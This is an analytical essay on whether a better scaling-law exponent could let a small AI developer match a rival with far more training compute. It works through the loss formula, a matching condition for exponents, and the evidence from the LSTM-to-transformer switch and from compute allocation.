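# Can a better scaling-law exponent let a small AI developer match one with far more compute?

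## The claim, and what a scaling-law exponent is

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its developer trains it by adjusting its internal numbers so that it better predicts a very large collection of writing, which takes computation, or "compute". The more compute the developer uses, the smaller the model's prediction errors become. This decline is regular enough that researchers describe it with a formula called a scaling law. The formula's exponent sets how fast the errors shrink as compute grows.

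Suppose one developer has 100 times the training compute of another. If both use the same methods, the larger one trains the better model. Now suppose the smaller developer discovers a method that makes error fall faster as compute grows. The method's advantage increases with scale, and at a large enough scale it could in principle be worth a factor of 100, which would let the smaller developer match the larger one. A method that cut the compute needed by a fixed factor of 3 would still leave the smaller developer behind by a factor of about 33.

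### Ideas against compute

The best-known bet on ideas comes from Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist of OpenAI and founder of a small laboratory called Safe Superintelligence (SSI). He explained it in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and said the field is now returning to research, "just with big computers". He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do. A few days later, The Decoder (2025) reported, he clarified that scaling would continue to bring improvements but that "something important" would still be missing.

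Sutskever argued mostly from history that a small laboratory can find the missing thing. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom, ran on two graphics processors (GPUs), and no experiment in the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64 GPUs. He also argued that the larger companies use much of their compute for serving customers and for product features, so the gap in research compute is smaller than the gap in fundraising. Patel, not fully persuaded, cited public estimates that OpenAI spends $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than the $3 billion SSI had then raised. He also noted that the transformer won acceptance only as people validated it with more and more compute. Sutskever agreed about the transformer. He also conceded that more compute helps in building the very best system, and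 that compute becomes one of the big differentiators when everyone works within the same paradigm.

SSI still thinks compute matters. In July 2026 it took a large investment from the chip maker Nvidia to multiply its compute tenfold within a year. The company's reason, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026), was that "our research is worth scaling". By late August it had raised $7 billion, and *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Globes, 2026) reported that a first model might be near. SSI appears not to have released one by early December. It has not published its method either. Sutskever complains that models generalise much worse than people do, but he does not state SSI's bet in terms of exponents. Restating it as a bet on a better exponent is one way to let outsiders check it.

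On the other side, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, give the most direct statistical case that compute determines which developers lead. Using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, they estimated how much of each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, came from training compute, from progress that all developers shared, and from the particular developer. For the highest-scoring models, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. The compute behind the top model grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 over the period, while shared progress had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. They conclude that developers without superior access to compute are likely to fall behind at the frontier. Their data come from years in which, by Sutskever's own description, everyone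 was doing the same thing, and he too would expect compute to determine which laboratories lead under those conditions.

### The formula

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a standard model, it is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model processes in training. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained a model called Chinchilla to test their own scaling law in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

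A scaling law predicts a model's error, measured as its loss. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. A loss of 1.9 nats means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens was about 15%.

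The loss cannot fall to zero, because text is partly unpredictable: many different words could reasonably end this sentence. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, therefore split the loss into two parts. The irreducible loss, E, estimates the randomness of the text itself. The reducible loss is everything above E, and it measures how far the model's predictions still are from the true probabilities. Only the reducible part falls with compute, and it falls as a power:

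L = E + A·C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C is training compute, A is the coefficient and α is the exponent. Reducible loss plotted against compute is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The exponent is the steepness of that line, and the coefficient sets its height.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses the values E = 1.7, A = 1070 and α = 0.155, which go back to the Chinchilla experiments. With these values, halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.155), or roughly 90, times the compute. Halving it again takes the same factor again, about 7,700 in all. An exponent twice as large, 0.31, would reduce the factor for one halving to about 9. The factor is so sensitive to α because it equals 2 raised to the power 1/α.

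With the same values, the formula gives a reducible loss of 0.20 and a total loss of 1.90 at 10^24 FLOP, and 0.10 and 1.80 at 10^26 FLOP. The developer with a hundred times more compute has slightly less than half the reducible loss, and its total loss is a tenth of a nat lower. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that models on small budgets will approach the best ones even without a special discovery, because each further multiple of compute reduces loss by a smaller absolute amount. The formula does not show whether a tenth of a nat is a small difference in what a model can do.

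An exponent means little unless we know whether its author subtracted the irreducible loss, E, before fitting. Henighan and colleagues list a compute exponent of 0.048 for language, about a third of Gundlach and colleagues' 0.155, but their figure describes the total loss because they could not obtain a meaningful estimate of E for natural language. On Gundlach and colleagues' curve, the reducible part is one third of the total loss at 10^20 FLOP, so a fit to the total loss near that point would give an exponent of about 0.05. Near 10^24 FLOP, it would give less than 0.02. A developer could therefore appear to have tripled a rival's exponent when the only difference is that the developer subtracted E and the rival did not.

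The formula is an empirical regularity, and it has a short history. Theorists had long derived power laws for how error should fall with more training examples. Hestness and colleagues, in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), presented their study as the first to chart such trends by experiment across a broad range of applications, and *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) described the power laws they observed in vision, language and speech as strikingly consistent. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI then showed that a language model's loss follows a power law in its size over many orders of magnitude. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with separate terms for size and data. Writing p and q for its two exponents, and P and Q for its two coefficients, it is

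L = E + P/N^p + Q/D^q

A developer with a fixed compute budget C must choose between a larger model and more data. Training is compute-optimal when that choice gives the lowest loss. Under this formula, the best N grows as C^(q/(p+q)) and the best D grows as C^(p/(p+q)). With these values, both terms shrink as C^(−pq/(p+q)), so the formula in N and D becomes the simpler one in C, with α = pq/(p+q). The exponent α therefore describes how loss falls for a developer who divides the budget optimally at every scale. Researchers still disagree about how to combine size and data, and *Skaling* (2026) proposes a hybrid of the Kaplan and Hoffmann forms.

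### Three ways to improve the curve

A new method can change any of the three constants. It can lower the coefficient A, which moves the straight line down without tilting it. It can raise the exponent α, which makes the line steeper. Or it can lower the irreducible loss E, the floor under the whole curve.

Researchers usually compare such changes in terms of compute. The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is how many times as much compute the old method would need to reach the same loss. If the new method at 10^24 FLOP reaches the same loss as the old one at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, its gain at that scale is 3.

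If the coefficient falls from A to A′, setting the two losses equal gives a gain of (A/A′)^(1/α), which does not depend on compute, C. At α = 0.155, a 10% lower coefficient gives a gain of about 2 for both a university laboratory and the largest company.

For a larger exponent α′ the compute does not drop out. Let C₀ be the crossing point, the amount of compute at which the old and new methods reach the same loss. The gain at compute C is then

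gain(C) = (C/C₀)^(α′/α − 1)

This is 1 at the crossing point, grows without limit above it, and is less than 1 below it, where the new method is worse than the old one. An improvement whose gain changes with compute is scale-dependent. Describing such an improvement as "ten times more efficient" is incomplete without the scale at which the gain was measured.

The table shows three hypothetical improvements to Gundlach and colleagues' curve: a coefficient 10% lower, an exponent 10% larger with its crossing point at 10^20 FLOP, and an irreducible loss 0.05 nats lower.

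| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from lower coefficient | Gain from larger exponent | Gain from lower irreducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 10^20 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 10^22 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 10^24 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 6.1 |
| 10^26 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 88 |

Of the first two methods, the one with the lower coefficient is better at 10^22 FLOP, and the one with the larger exponent is better at 10^24. The gain from a larger exponent also builds slowly, and in this example it reaches a factor of 4 only at a million times the compute at the crossing point.

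Lowering the irreducible loss, E, appears to help most. The gain becomes infinite at a little under 10^28 FLOP, because beyond that point the new method's loss is lower than the old method could reach with any amount of compute. It is also the hardest genuine improvement to make. If E is the randomness of the text, no training method can lower it on the same text with the same information. A fitted E can still fall for other reasons. The old method may have had a limit of its own that was included in the fitted E, or the new model may use more of the preceding text, which makes the next token easier to predict. The developer may also have switched to more predictable text or to different tokens, in which case the two losses no longer measure the same thing.

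Published estimates of progress are often a single number, which can reflect the estimation method as much as the facts. The factor of 7.5 that Mertens and colleagues report for shared progress is an example. Their regression assumes that every developer and period has the same slope on the logarithm of compute and that they differ only by a constant shift. A developer with a steeper slope could therefore appear only as an unusually efficient company or as unexplained variation between models. Their evidence that compute has dominated at the frontier is strong and, in my reading, more direct than any rival study's. But the study was not designed to detect a change in slope.

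### The exponent for model size

Papers on scaling laws also report an exponent for model size. The compute-optimal number of parameters grows as C^a, where C is compute. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) distinguishes this allocation exponent from the exponent for loss. For language, Henighan and colleagues list 0.048 for loss against compute and 0.73 for model size against compute.

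The allocation exponent and the loss exponent are not interchangeable. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the allocation exponent is q/(p+q) and the loss exponent is pq/(p+q). A discovery that doubled both p and q would double the loss exponent, which would be a major advance, but it would not change the allocation exponent.

The confusion matters because the best-known change of exponent concerns allocation. Kaplan and colleagues estimated a at 0.73, and Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it at about 0.5. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes the difference mainly to how each team counted parameters and to the small models in the earlier study. Under the revised estimate, developers should spend less of each compute budget on model size and more on data. This saves compute, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) derives the saving as a function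 of C, so the revision is itself a scale-dependent improvement. But the size of the saving has to be calculated from the loss curves, because the change from 0.73 to 0.5 doesn't determine it.

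## How much better the exponent must be

If both methods have the same irreducible loss, the loss exponent that a smaller developer needs depends only on the compute gap and on how far the larger developer's training compute is above the point where the two loss curves cross.

### The matching condition

Suppose the larger developer uses an old method with exponent α_old, and the smaller developer uses a new method with exponent α_new. Both methods have the same irreducible loss, E, and both leave the same reducible loss, R, at the crossing point C₀. Measured from that point, the two curves are

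old method: L − E = R·(C/C₀)^(−α_old)

new method: L − E = R·(C/C₀)^(−α_new)

The algebra is simpler in orders of magnitude, or powers of ten. Suppose the larger developer's compute budget is X orders of magnitude above C₀, and the smaller developer's is K orders of magnitude below the larger developer's, so a 100-fold gap means K = 2. The smaller developer's budget is then X − K orders of magnitude above C₀.

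The larger developer ends with a reducible loss of R·10^(−α_old·X), and the smaller one with R·10^(−α_new·(X−K)). The smaller developer matches the larger if its reducible loss is no higher. R cancels, which leaves

α_new·(X − K) ≥ α_old·X

When X is greater than K, dividing both sides gives the matching condition:

α_new/α_old ≥ X/(X − K)

When X is K or less, no exponent is large enough, because the smaller developer's budget is then at or below the crossing point, where a steeper curve either makes no difference or makes its model worse.

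The condition applies only if the larger developer keeps using the old method. If it adopts the new one, it regains its lead. The condition also covers only loss, and two models with the same loss can differ in what they can do.

If the budgets are 10^26 and 10^24 FLOP and the crossing point is at 10^20, then X = 6 and K = 2. On the curve from Gundlach and colleagues, α_old is 0.155, so the exponent must grow by a factor of 6/4 = 1.5, to about 0.233. At the crossing point, both methods leave 0.85 nats of reducible loss. With the old method, six more orders of magnitude of compute reduce this to 0.85 × 10^(−0.155 × 6) = 0.10. The new method needs only four, because 0.155 × 6 and 0.2325 × 4 are both 0.93. With E at 1.7, both developers finish at a total loss of 1.80, whereas the smaller developer would have finished at 1.90 with the old method.

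An exponent 1.5 times as large is a big change. It would cut the increase in compute needed to halve the reducible loss from about 90-fold to about 20-fold. In the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the transformer's exponent was about 1.4 times that of the LSTM, the older kind of network it replaced.

### Training budgets in 2026

Public estimates of training compute are rough, especially for closed models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and puts OpenAI's GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10^25. It labels both estimates speculative. Its estimates for recent open models from Chinese developers are much lower: 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, 4.4 × 10^24 for Zhipu's GLM-4.7 and 4.2 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Epoch AI labels these estimates "likely", a firmer rating than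 speculative.

GPT-5 therefore had about 11 times as much training compute as Kimi K2.5, and Grok 4 had about 86 times as much. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses a gap of about tenfold in compute between the frontier companies and their poorer competitors. That figure refers mainly to whole compute budgets, which also cover experiments and serving users, but the matching condition depends only on the compute in the training runs that produce the two models.

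The table below applies the condition to these estimates, again with the crossing point at 10^20 FLOP and an old exponent of 0.155. The last row is for a developer whose largest possible training run is the size of Chinchilla's, about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

| Larger run | Smaller run | Compute gap | Required ratio of exponents | Required new exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Kimi K2.5 | 11 | 1.22 | 0.19 |
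| Grok 4 | Kimi K2.5 | 86 | 1.41 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4 | A run of Chinchilla's size | 830 | 1.77 | 0.27 |

These runs date from 2025 and January 2026, apart from the Chinchilla-sized one, and the frontier has moved since. Epoch AI's table gives no compute figure for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, both from April 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, frontier training compute has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. Extending that trend from GPT-5 to December 2026 gives about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, while starting from Grok 4 gives about 5 × 10^27. A budget of 10^26 FLOP is no longer among the largest in the field. Grok-3 was the first model to exceed it, in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected that around 30 models would do so by the start of 2027.

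The budgets in the worked example are therefore probably about an order of magnitude too low for late 2026. Raising them to 10^27 and 10^25 FLOP lowers the required ratio from 1.5 to 1.4, so the example remains a fair guide.

Growth in compute helps the smaller developer only if it keeps pace with the larger one. If both developers' compute grows fivefold a year, X rises while K stays the same, so the required ratio slowly falls. If the smaller developer stays at 10^24 FLOP while the larger one grows fivefold a year from 10^26, the required ratio rises from 1.5 to about 1.67 after one year and 1.85 after two.

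### Why the crossing point matters as much as the exponent

The required ratio depends on how X compares with K. The table gives the ratio for three compute gaps and four distances between the crossing point and the larger developer's budget.

| Larger developer's budget above C₀ | Gap of 10 (K = 1) | Gap of 100 (K = 2) | Gap of 1,000 (K = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = 3 | 1.5 | 3.0 | impossible |
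| X = 4 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| X = 6 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| X = 8 | 1.14 | 1.33 | 1.6 |

If the larger developer has 10^26 FLOP, these rows correspond to crossing points at 10^23, 10^22, 10^20 and 10^18 FLOP. With a compute gap of 100, moving the crossing point from 10^18 to 10^20 raises the required exponent from about 0.21 to 0.23, while moving it from 10^22 to 10^23 raises it from 0.31 to 0.47. With a crossing point at 10^24, no exponent is high enough, because the smaller developer's entire budget only reaches the point where the two methods perform equally.

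Rearranging the condition shows how large a gap a given improvement can cover:

K ≤ (X − K) × (α_new/α_old − 1)

The compute gap that a smaller developer can close, measured in orders of magnitude, equals the number of orders of magnitude by which its budget exceeds the crossing point, multiplied by the fractional improvement in its exponent. With a 50% better exponent, a budget four orders of magnitude above the crossing point closes a hundredfold gap. With a 10% better exponent, the budget must be twenty orders of magnitude above the crossing point, which means a training run of 10^40 FLOP if the crossing point is 10^20. A 10% improvement would be a real discovery, but it could not close a hundredfold gap with any currently foreseeable budget unless the crossing point were implausibly low.

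A high crossing point also makes the new method's advantage hard to recognise. In the worked example, a researcher testing the new method at 10^18 FLOP would get a loss of 4.18, against 3.44 for the old method. At that scale the new method needs ten times as much compute to match the old one, and most researchers would drop it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* raises the possibility that some algorithms do worse at small scale and better at large scale, and concludes that limits on compute can hold back the discovery of better algorithms as well as their use.

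*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by the research organisation Forethought, argues that more compute per experiment makes such improvements easier to see, because their advantage grows until it outweighs careful tuning of the old method. It gives the example of a world in which nobody had discovered the transformer. A badly built transformer in 2026 might be only 100 times better than an LSTM, where a good one would be 1,000 times better, but researchers would still notice the improvement.

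If the crossing point is high, the larger developer is better placed to find the method and has more room to use it. A low crossing point gives the smaller developer plenty of room, but also gives it to the many other people with enough compute to run the experiments. Forethought describes possible improvements as pools that open at different levels of compute, which researchers explore more thoroughly as more of them have enough compute to work there. On this view, universities and companies have been exploring the pools at 10^18 or 10^20 FLOP for years.

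This picture is a model of research, not a measurement of it, and a good method can stay hidden because the scale at which it appears to overtake the old one depends on tuning. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* notes that the field took many years to find the best way to scale transformers, and that other designs might need similar effort. A poorly tuned new method may appear to overtake the old one at 10^22 FLOP when a well-tuned version would do so at 10^19. A small developer that bets on a better exponent is therefore partly betting that it can do this tuning before anyone else thinks it worthwhile.

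### Constant-factor gains

A method that only lowers the coefficient must make up for the whole compute gap, whatever scale the developers train at. If the larger developer has 100 times the compute, the method must cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 100.

Reported gains are usually far smaller than that. Moonshot reports that changes to architecture, training and data made its Kimi K3 model about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as Kimi K2. If that factor holds at every scale, a smaller developer would need five such improvements in a row to reach a factor of about 100, and the larger developer would have to copy none of them.

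The gains from the five improvements would also have to multiply fully, and often such gains don't. In one test in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, researchers reversed four transformer refinements, first separately and then together. Multiplying the separate effects predicted a combined gain of 3.55x, but the measured gain was 1.33x.

A constant-factor gain is more useful in combination with a better exponent. Suppose that the new method also has a gain of M orders of magnitude at C₀, meaning that with C₀/10^M of compute it reaches the loss that the old method reaches with C₀. The new curve then starts from the same loss M orders of magnitude earlier. The smaller developer trains X − K + M orders of magnitude beyond that start, and the matching condition becomes

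α_new/α_old ≥ X/(X − K + M)

K and M appear only as a difference, so each order of magnitude of constant gain cancels one order of magnitude of the compute gap. When M equals K, the required ratio is 1, so the old exponent is enough.

With Moonshot's factor of 2.5, M is about 0.4. In the worked example, this lowers the required ratio from 1.5 to 1.36 and the required exponent from 0.233 to 0.211. A tenfold gain would lower the exponent to 0.186. A gain of about 3.2 (M = 0.5) lowers the required ratio to 1.33, the same as moving the crossing point from 10^20 to 10^18 with no gain. The two are equivalent because a gain at C₀ means that the curves cross at a smaller scale, and C₀ is only the scale at which someone measured the gain.

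Better hardware and software can narrow the gap in the same way. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* (Lu, 2026) separates the exponent from the efficiency with which a developer turns power and time into training compute. Lower numerical precision and faster code, for example, let a developer get more training from the same energy, but they don't change how loss depends on compute. If a smaller developer gets twice as much training compute from each unit of energy as its rival, a hundredfold gap in energy becomes a fiftyfold gap in compute, which removes only about 0.3 of the two orders of magnitude.

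### Whose compute the gain refers to

When a method improves the exponent, "a gain of 100 at 10^26 FLOP" is ambiguous, because 10^26 FLOP could be the budget of the new method or the old one.

The formula given earlier for the gain, (C/C₀)^(α_new/α_old − 1), takes C to be the new method's budget. If C is the old method's budget, the question is how many times less the new method would need, and the gain is

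(C/C₀)^(1 − α_old/α_new)

In the worked example, the new method's exponent is 1.5 times the old method's, and the curves cross at 10^20 FLOP. A new-method run of 10^26 FLOP matches an old-method run of 10^29 FLOP, a gain of 1,000 times. An old-method run of 10^26 FLOP matches a new-method run of 10^24 FLOP, a gain of 100 times. The gains differ because the first is calculated for a new-method run of 10^26 FLOP and the second for an old-method run of that size.

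Suppose a small developer with 10^24 FLOP announces a gain of 100 at 10^26 FLOP, with the curves crossing at 10^20 FLOP. If 10^26 is the old method's budget, the developer can match a rival that trains at that scale. If it is the new method's budget, the new exponent is 1.33 times the old one, and the gain at the developer's own 10^24 FLOP is about 22, which falls short of the 100 it needs by a factor of nearly 5.

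Published definitions of the compute gain differ in what they hold fixed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* fixes the old method's budget, while Forethought fixes the level of performance. Forethought's definition is unambiguous, but its example is not. It describes a method that gains a factor of 2 at 10^15 FLOP and 1,000 at 10^25, without specifying whether those FLOP belong to the new method or the old one. The new method's exponent is 1.27 times as large in the first case and 1.37 times as large in the second. If the larger developer has 100 times the compute, that difference can determine whether the smaller one catches up.

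The choice of definition also affects the condition that includes M. If the new method has the budget C₀ and the old method needs 10^M times as much to match it, the required ratio is (X − M)/(X − K). In the worked example with Moonshot's factor of 2.5, this ratio is 1.40, compared with 1.36 under the other definition.

### If the new method changes the irreducible loss

So far both methods have had the same irreducible loss. If the new method has a lower one, the smaller developer can match the larger one's total loss even with a higher reducible loss.

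Suppose the new method in the worked example lowers E from 1.70 to 1.65, and the total losses still cross at 10^20 FLOP. To match the larger developer's final loss of 1.80, the smaller developer then needs to bring its reducible loss down only to 0.15 nats, so the required exponent falls from 0.233 to 0.195. Raising E by the same amount, to 1.75, has a larger effect and increases the required exponent to 0.30. If the new method raises E by 0.10 or more, the smaller developer can't reach 1.80 with any exponent.

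A new method could realistically have a steeper curve but a higher floor. For instance, a model that uses less of the preceding text might learn faster but have a worse best achievable loss. Such a method can be better than the old one over only a limited range of compute. With E at 1.75 and an exponent of 0.30, the new method has the lower loss between 10^20 and about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and the old method has the lower loss beyond that.

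A lower floor, E, could also let the smaller developer match the larger one with the coefficient and exponent unchanged. E would have to fall by 0.104 nats, the entire difference between the two developers' losses under the old method. If E falls by more than 0.204 nats, the smaller developer's loss at 10^24 FLOP is below 1.70, the old method's floor. The larger developer then can't catch up using the old method, however much compute it uses.

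There is little evidence that a new method can lower the irreducible loss on the same text. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, fits for an LSTM, an early-style transformer and a modern transformer all gave an irreducible loss close to 1.9, as expected if it depends on the text and not on the model. This is weak support because the experiments were small. At 10^17 FLOP, the modern transformer's fitted curve still has more than 2 nats of reducible loss, and a curve that far above the irreducible loss gives little information about its value.

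*A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* compares two scaling laws that nearly agree over a limited range of compute but diverge well beyond it. The law of Kaplan and colleagues has no constant term and an exponent of 0.05 in compute, while that of Hoffmann and colleagues has a constant term of 1.69 and exponents of about 0.15. The note's formulas give losses of 2.64 for the Kaplan law and 2.61 for the Hoffmann law at 10^20 FLOP, 2.10 and 2.14 at 10^22, and 1.32 and 1.80 at 10^26. The Kaplan law predicts a much lower loss at 10^26, even though its exponent is about a third as large, because it has no constant term. A developer with only its own runs between 10^20 and 10^22 FLOP could fit either kind of curve to them and reach opposite conclusions about its prospects.

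Even good data leave the floor, or irreducible loss, uncertain. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it at 1.69 nats, and a later team that refitted their data got about 1.8. The difference of about 0.11 nats is about as large as the 0.10-nat reduction in loss from a hundredfold compute advantage in the worked example.

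## Which past improvements changed the exponent

The transformer is the only new language-model architecture with direct experimental evidence of a substantially better exponent than the design it replaced, and that evidence comes from very small models. Correcting how developers divide compute between model size and data also made the scaling curve steeper. Most other improvements that researchers have compared across scales, including mixture-of-experts models and new optimizers, save roughly the same share of compute at each scale.

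### From the LSTM to the transformer

The evidence on the transformer comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which began with a mismatch between two measures of progress. In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated from hundreds of published language models that algorithms had become about 22,000 times more compute-efficient between 2012 and 2023. Laboratory tests of individual improvements showed far smaller gains.

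In those tests, the researchers replaced one component at a time in a 3.6-million-parameter transformer with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. It needed 1.67 times as much with the older SGD optimizer instead of Adam, and 1.87 times as much with an older placement of the normalisation layers. Other components mattered less. All the improvements together, including the switch from the LSTM, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Adding other studies' estimates for mixture-of-experts, better data and better tokenizers (programs that split text into tokens) raised the total gain to about 76, but 22,000 is still 290 times larger.

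Part of the mismatch may arise because the 22,000 estimate is too high. In historical data, models with more compute also tend to have better algorithms, and Parker Whitfill argues that correcting for this kind of bias could lower the estimate by about an order of magnitude. The component tests also stopped at a very small scale. A transformer reaches a loss of 5.3 with only about 10^15 FLOP, and some improvements may help much more at larger scales.

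To check this, the researchers trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size on C4, a public collection of web text. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward, while a transformer can look directly at all earlier tokens. The transformers had about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had about 1.6 million to 20.5 million. One set of transformers used current components, and another used components from about 2017.

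The researchers tuned the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) separately for each architecture, because a design whose settings get worse as it grows will appear to have a smaller exponent. They tried eight rates at each of eleven sizes and fitted a curve to predict the best rate at any size. They then subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best runs above 10^16 FLOP.

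| Model family | Exponent | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 |
| Transformer with 2017 components | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| Transformer with current components | 0.093 | 86.2 |

The switch from the LSTM to a 2017-style transformer raised the exponent by a third. Later components raised it by another 4 or 5%, but even if that gain is real, it would amount to less than a factor of two over six orders of magnitude of compute. The transformers' higher coefficients don't make them worse, because the coefficient is the height of the line at 1 FLOP, and a steeper line through the same region has to start higher.

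The transformer's advantage grows with scale because the slopes differ. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Extrapolating to 2017 training budgets gives an advantage of about 77-fold.

Extrapolating further, to a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, gives a total gain of 3,360 times from all the changes. This is the product of a factor of 352 from switching from the LSTM to the transformer, 3.7 from a better split between model size and data, and 2.6 from changes that have the same effect at every scale. The first two factors depend on scale, and together they make up 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' estimate.

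The figure of 3,360 also depends on whether the compute budget is the new method's or the old one's. The two scale-dependent changes together account for a factor of about 1,300. The fitted curves for the LSTM and the 2017-style transformer give a similar factor, about 1,400, if 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP is the transformer's budget, but only about 230 if it is the LSTM's. For a smaller developer trying to match a rival that still uses the old method, the relevant figure is the one based on the old method's budget.

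### How firm the exponents are

The statistical error on each exponent is small, at most 0.001, but it covers only the fit of a line to the points. The researchers expect tuning, the choice of irreducible loss and the data to matter more, so they tested how the total would change if the gap between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents were 25% smaller or larger. The total ranged from 485 to 35,860 when they kept the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed and tilted the line around that point. It ranged from 17 to 2.16 million when they instead kept the coefficient fixed, which tilts the line around 1 FLOP and so also changes the losses in the measured range.

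The first range is the fairer test because it is based on what the experiments measured, though it still spans a factor of 74. The finding that the transformer has a steeper curve than the LSTM is much firmer than any particular figure for its advantage at modern scale. Epoch AI makes the related criticism that the study extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond its experiments, and that the way gains depend on scale could change with scale.

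The LSTM may also have had a disadvantage, because the team found very little published work on how to scale it. They used a plain, one-layer LSTM of the kind available before the transformer, and left out later versions such as xLSTM. Newer recurrent networks may do better than this LSTM's exponent of 0.067.

Exponents from different studies are even harder to compare. The transformer's 0.093 is consistent with the 0.092 to 0.106 found in a separate study that used the same tokenizer. Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.154 for Chinchilla, using a different tokenizer and different data. That gap is larger than the one between the LSTM and the transformer, so a developer who compares its own exponent with a published one could easily mistake the effect of a different tokenizer or different data for a better method.

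### What a change of that size would be worth now

The current transformer's exponent is about 1.39 times the LSTM's, the largest architectural improvement on record. Suppose a new method improved on today's transformers by the same ratio, with a crossing point at 10^20 FLOP, and the larger developer used 10^26 FLOP. By the matching condition, a smaller developer using the new method could match the larger one with about 48 times less compute. A developer with a hundredth of its rival's compute would still need about twice as much as it had.

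If the LSTM's true exponent made the difference between the exponents 25% smaller, their ratio would be 1.27, and by the same calculation the improvement would offset an 18-fold compute gap. If the difference were 25% larger, the ratio would be 1.54 and the improvement would offset a 125-fold gap. The uncertainty in the one well-studied example is therefore too large to tell whether a repeat of it would close a hundredfold gap.

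The transformer overtook the LSTM far below 10^20 FLOP. It was already well ahead at 10^16 FLOP, near the bottom of the fitted range. The two fitted lines meet near 10^13 FLOP if extended downwards, a scale at which neither model has learned much. That figure is rough because it lies three orders of magnitude below the fitted range.

If the curves cross at 10^13 FLOP, a transformer would match an LSTM trained with 10^26 FLOP using roughly 4,500 times less compute. The steeper slope above 10^20 FLOP accounts for a factor of about 48, and the remaining factor of about 90 is an advantage the transformer had already built up by 10^20. A developer that had kept the transformer to itself while everyone else scaled LSTMs could have matched rivals with thousands of times its compute.

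But an improvement with such a low crossing point is easy for others to notice. The final experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* took three days on eight V100 GPUs, which Nvidia introduced in 2017. A new method now also has to beat a transformer that researchers have refined for nine years, so it will probably cross over at a higher scale than the transformer did. The 48-fold example is probably a better guide to a new discovery than the 4,500-fold one.

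### Dividing compute between model size and data

The other scale-dependent change in the total of 3,360 is the switch from Kaplan and colleagues' rule for dividing compute between model size and training data to Hoffmann and colleagues' rule. It required no new architecture or optimizer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* assumes that Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla formula is correct and calculates what a developer would lose by following Kaplan and colleagues' rule.

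The older rule increases model size much faster than training data, so at large scale nearly all the remaining reducible loss comes from the shortage of data. Under the Chinchilla formula, that part of the loss falls as D^(−0.28), where D is the number of tokens. Because D grows only as C^0.27, where C is compute, the reducible loss falls roughly as C^(−0.076), about half as steeply as the C^(−0.154) of a compute-optimal developer.

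The paper classifies this as scale-dependent progress without a change in the exponent, because the older rule doesn't produce a single power law. At large enough scale, though, the effect is the same as doubling the exponent. The paper's formula gives a saving of 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about 18-fold at 10^24 and about 130-fold at 10^26.

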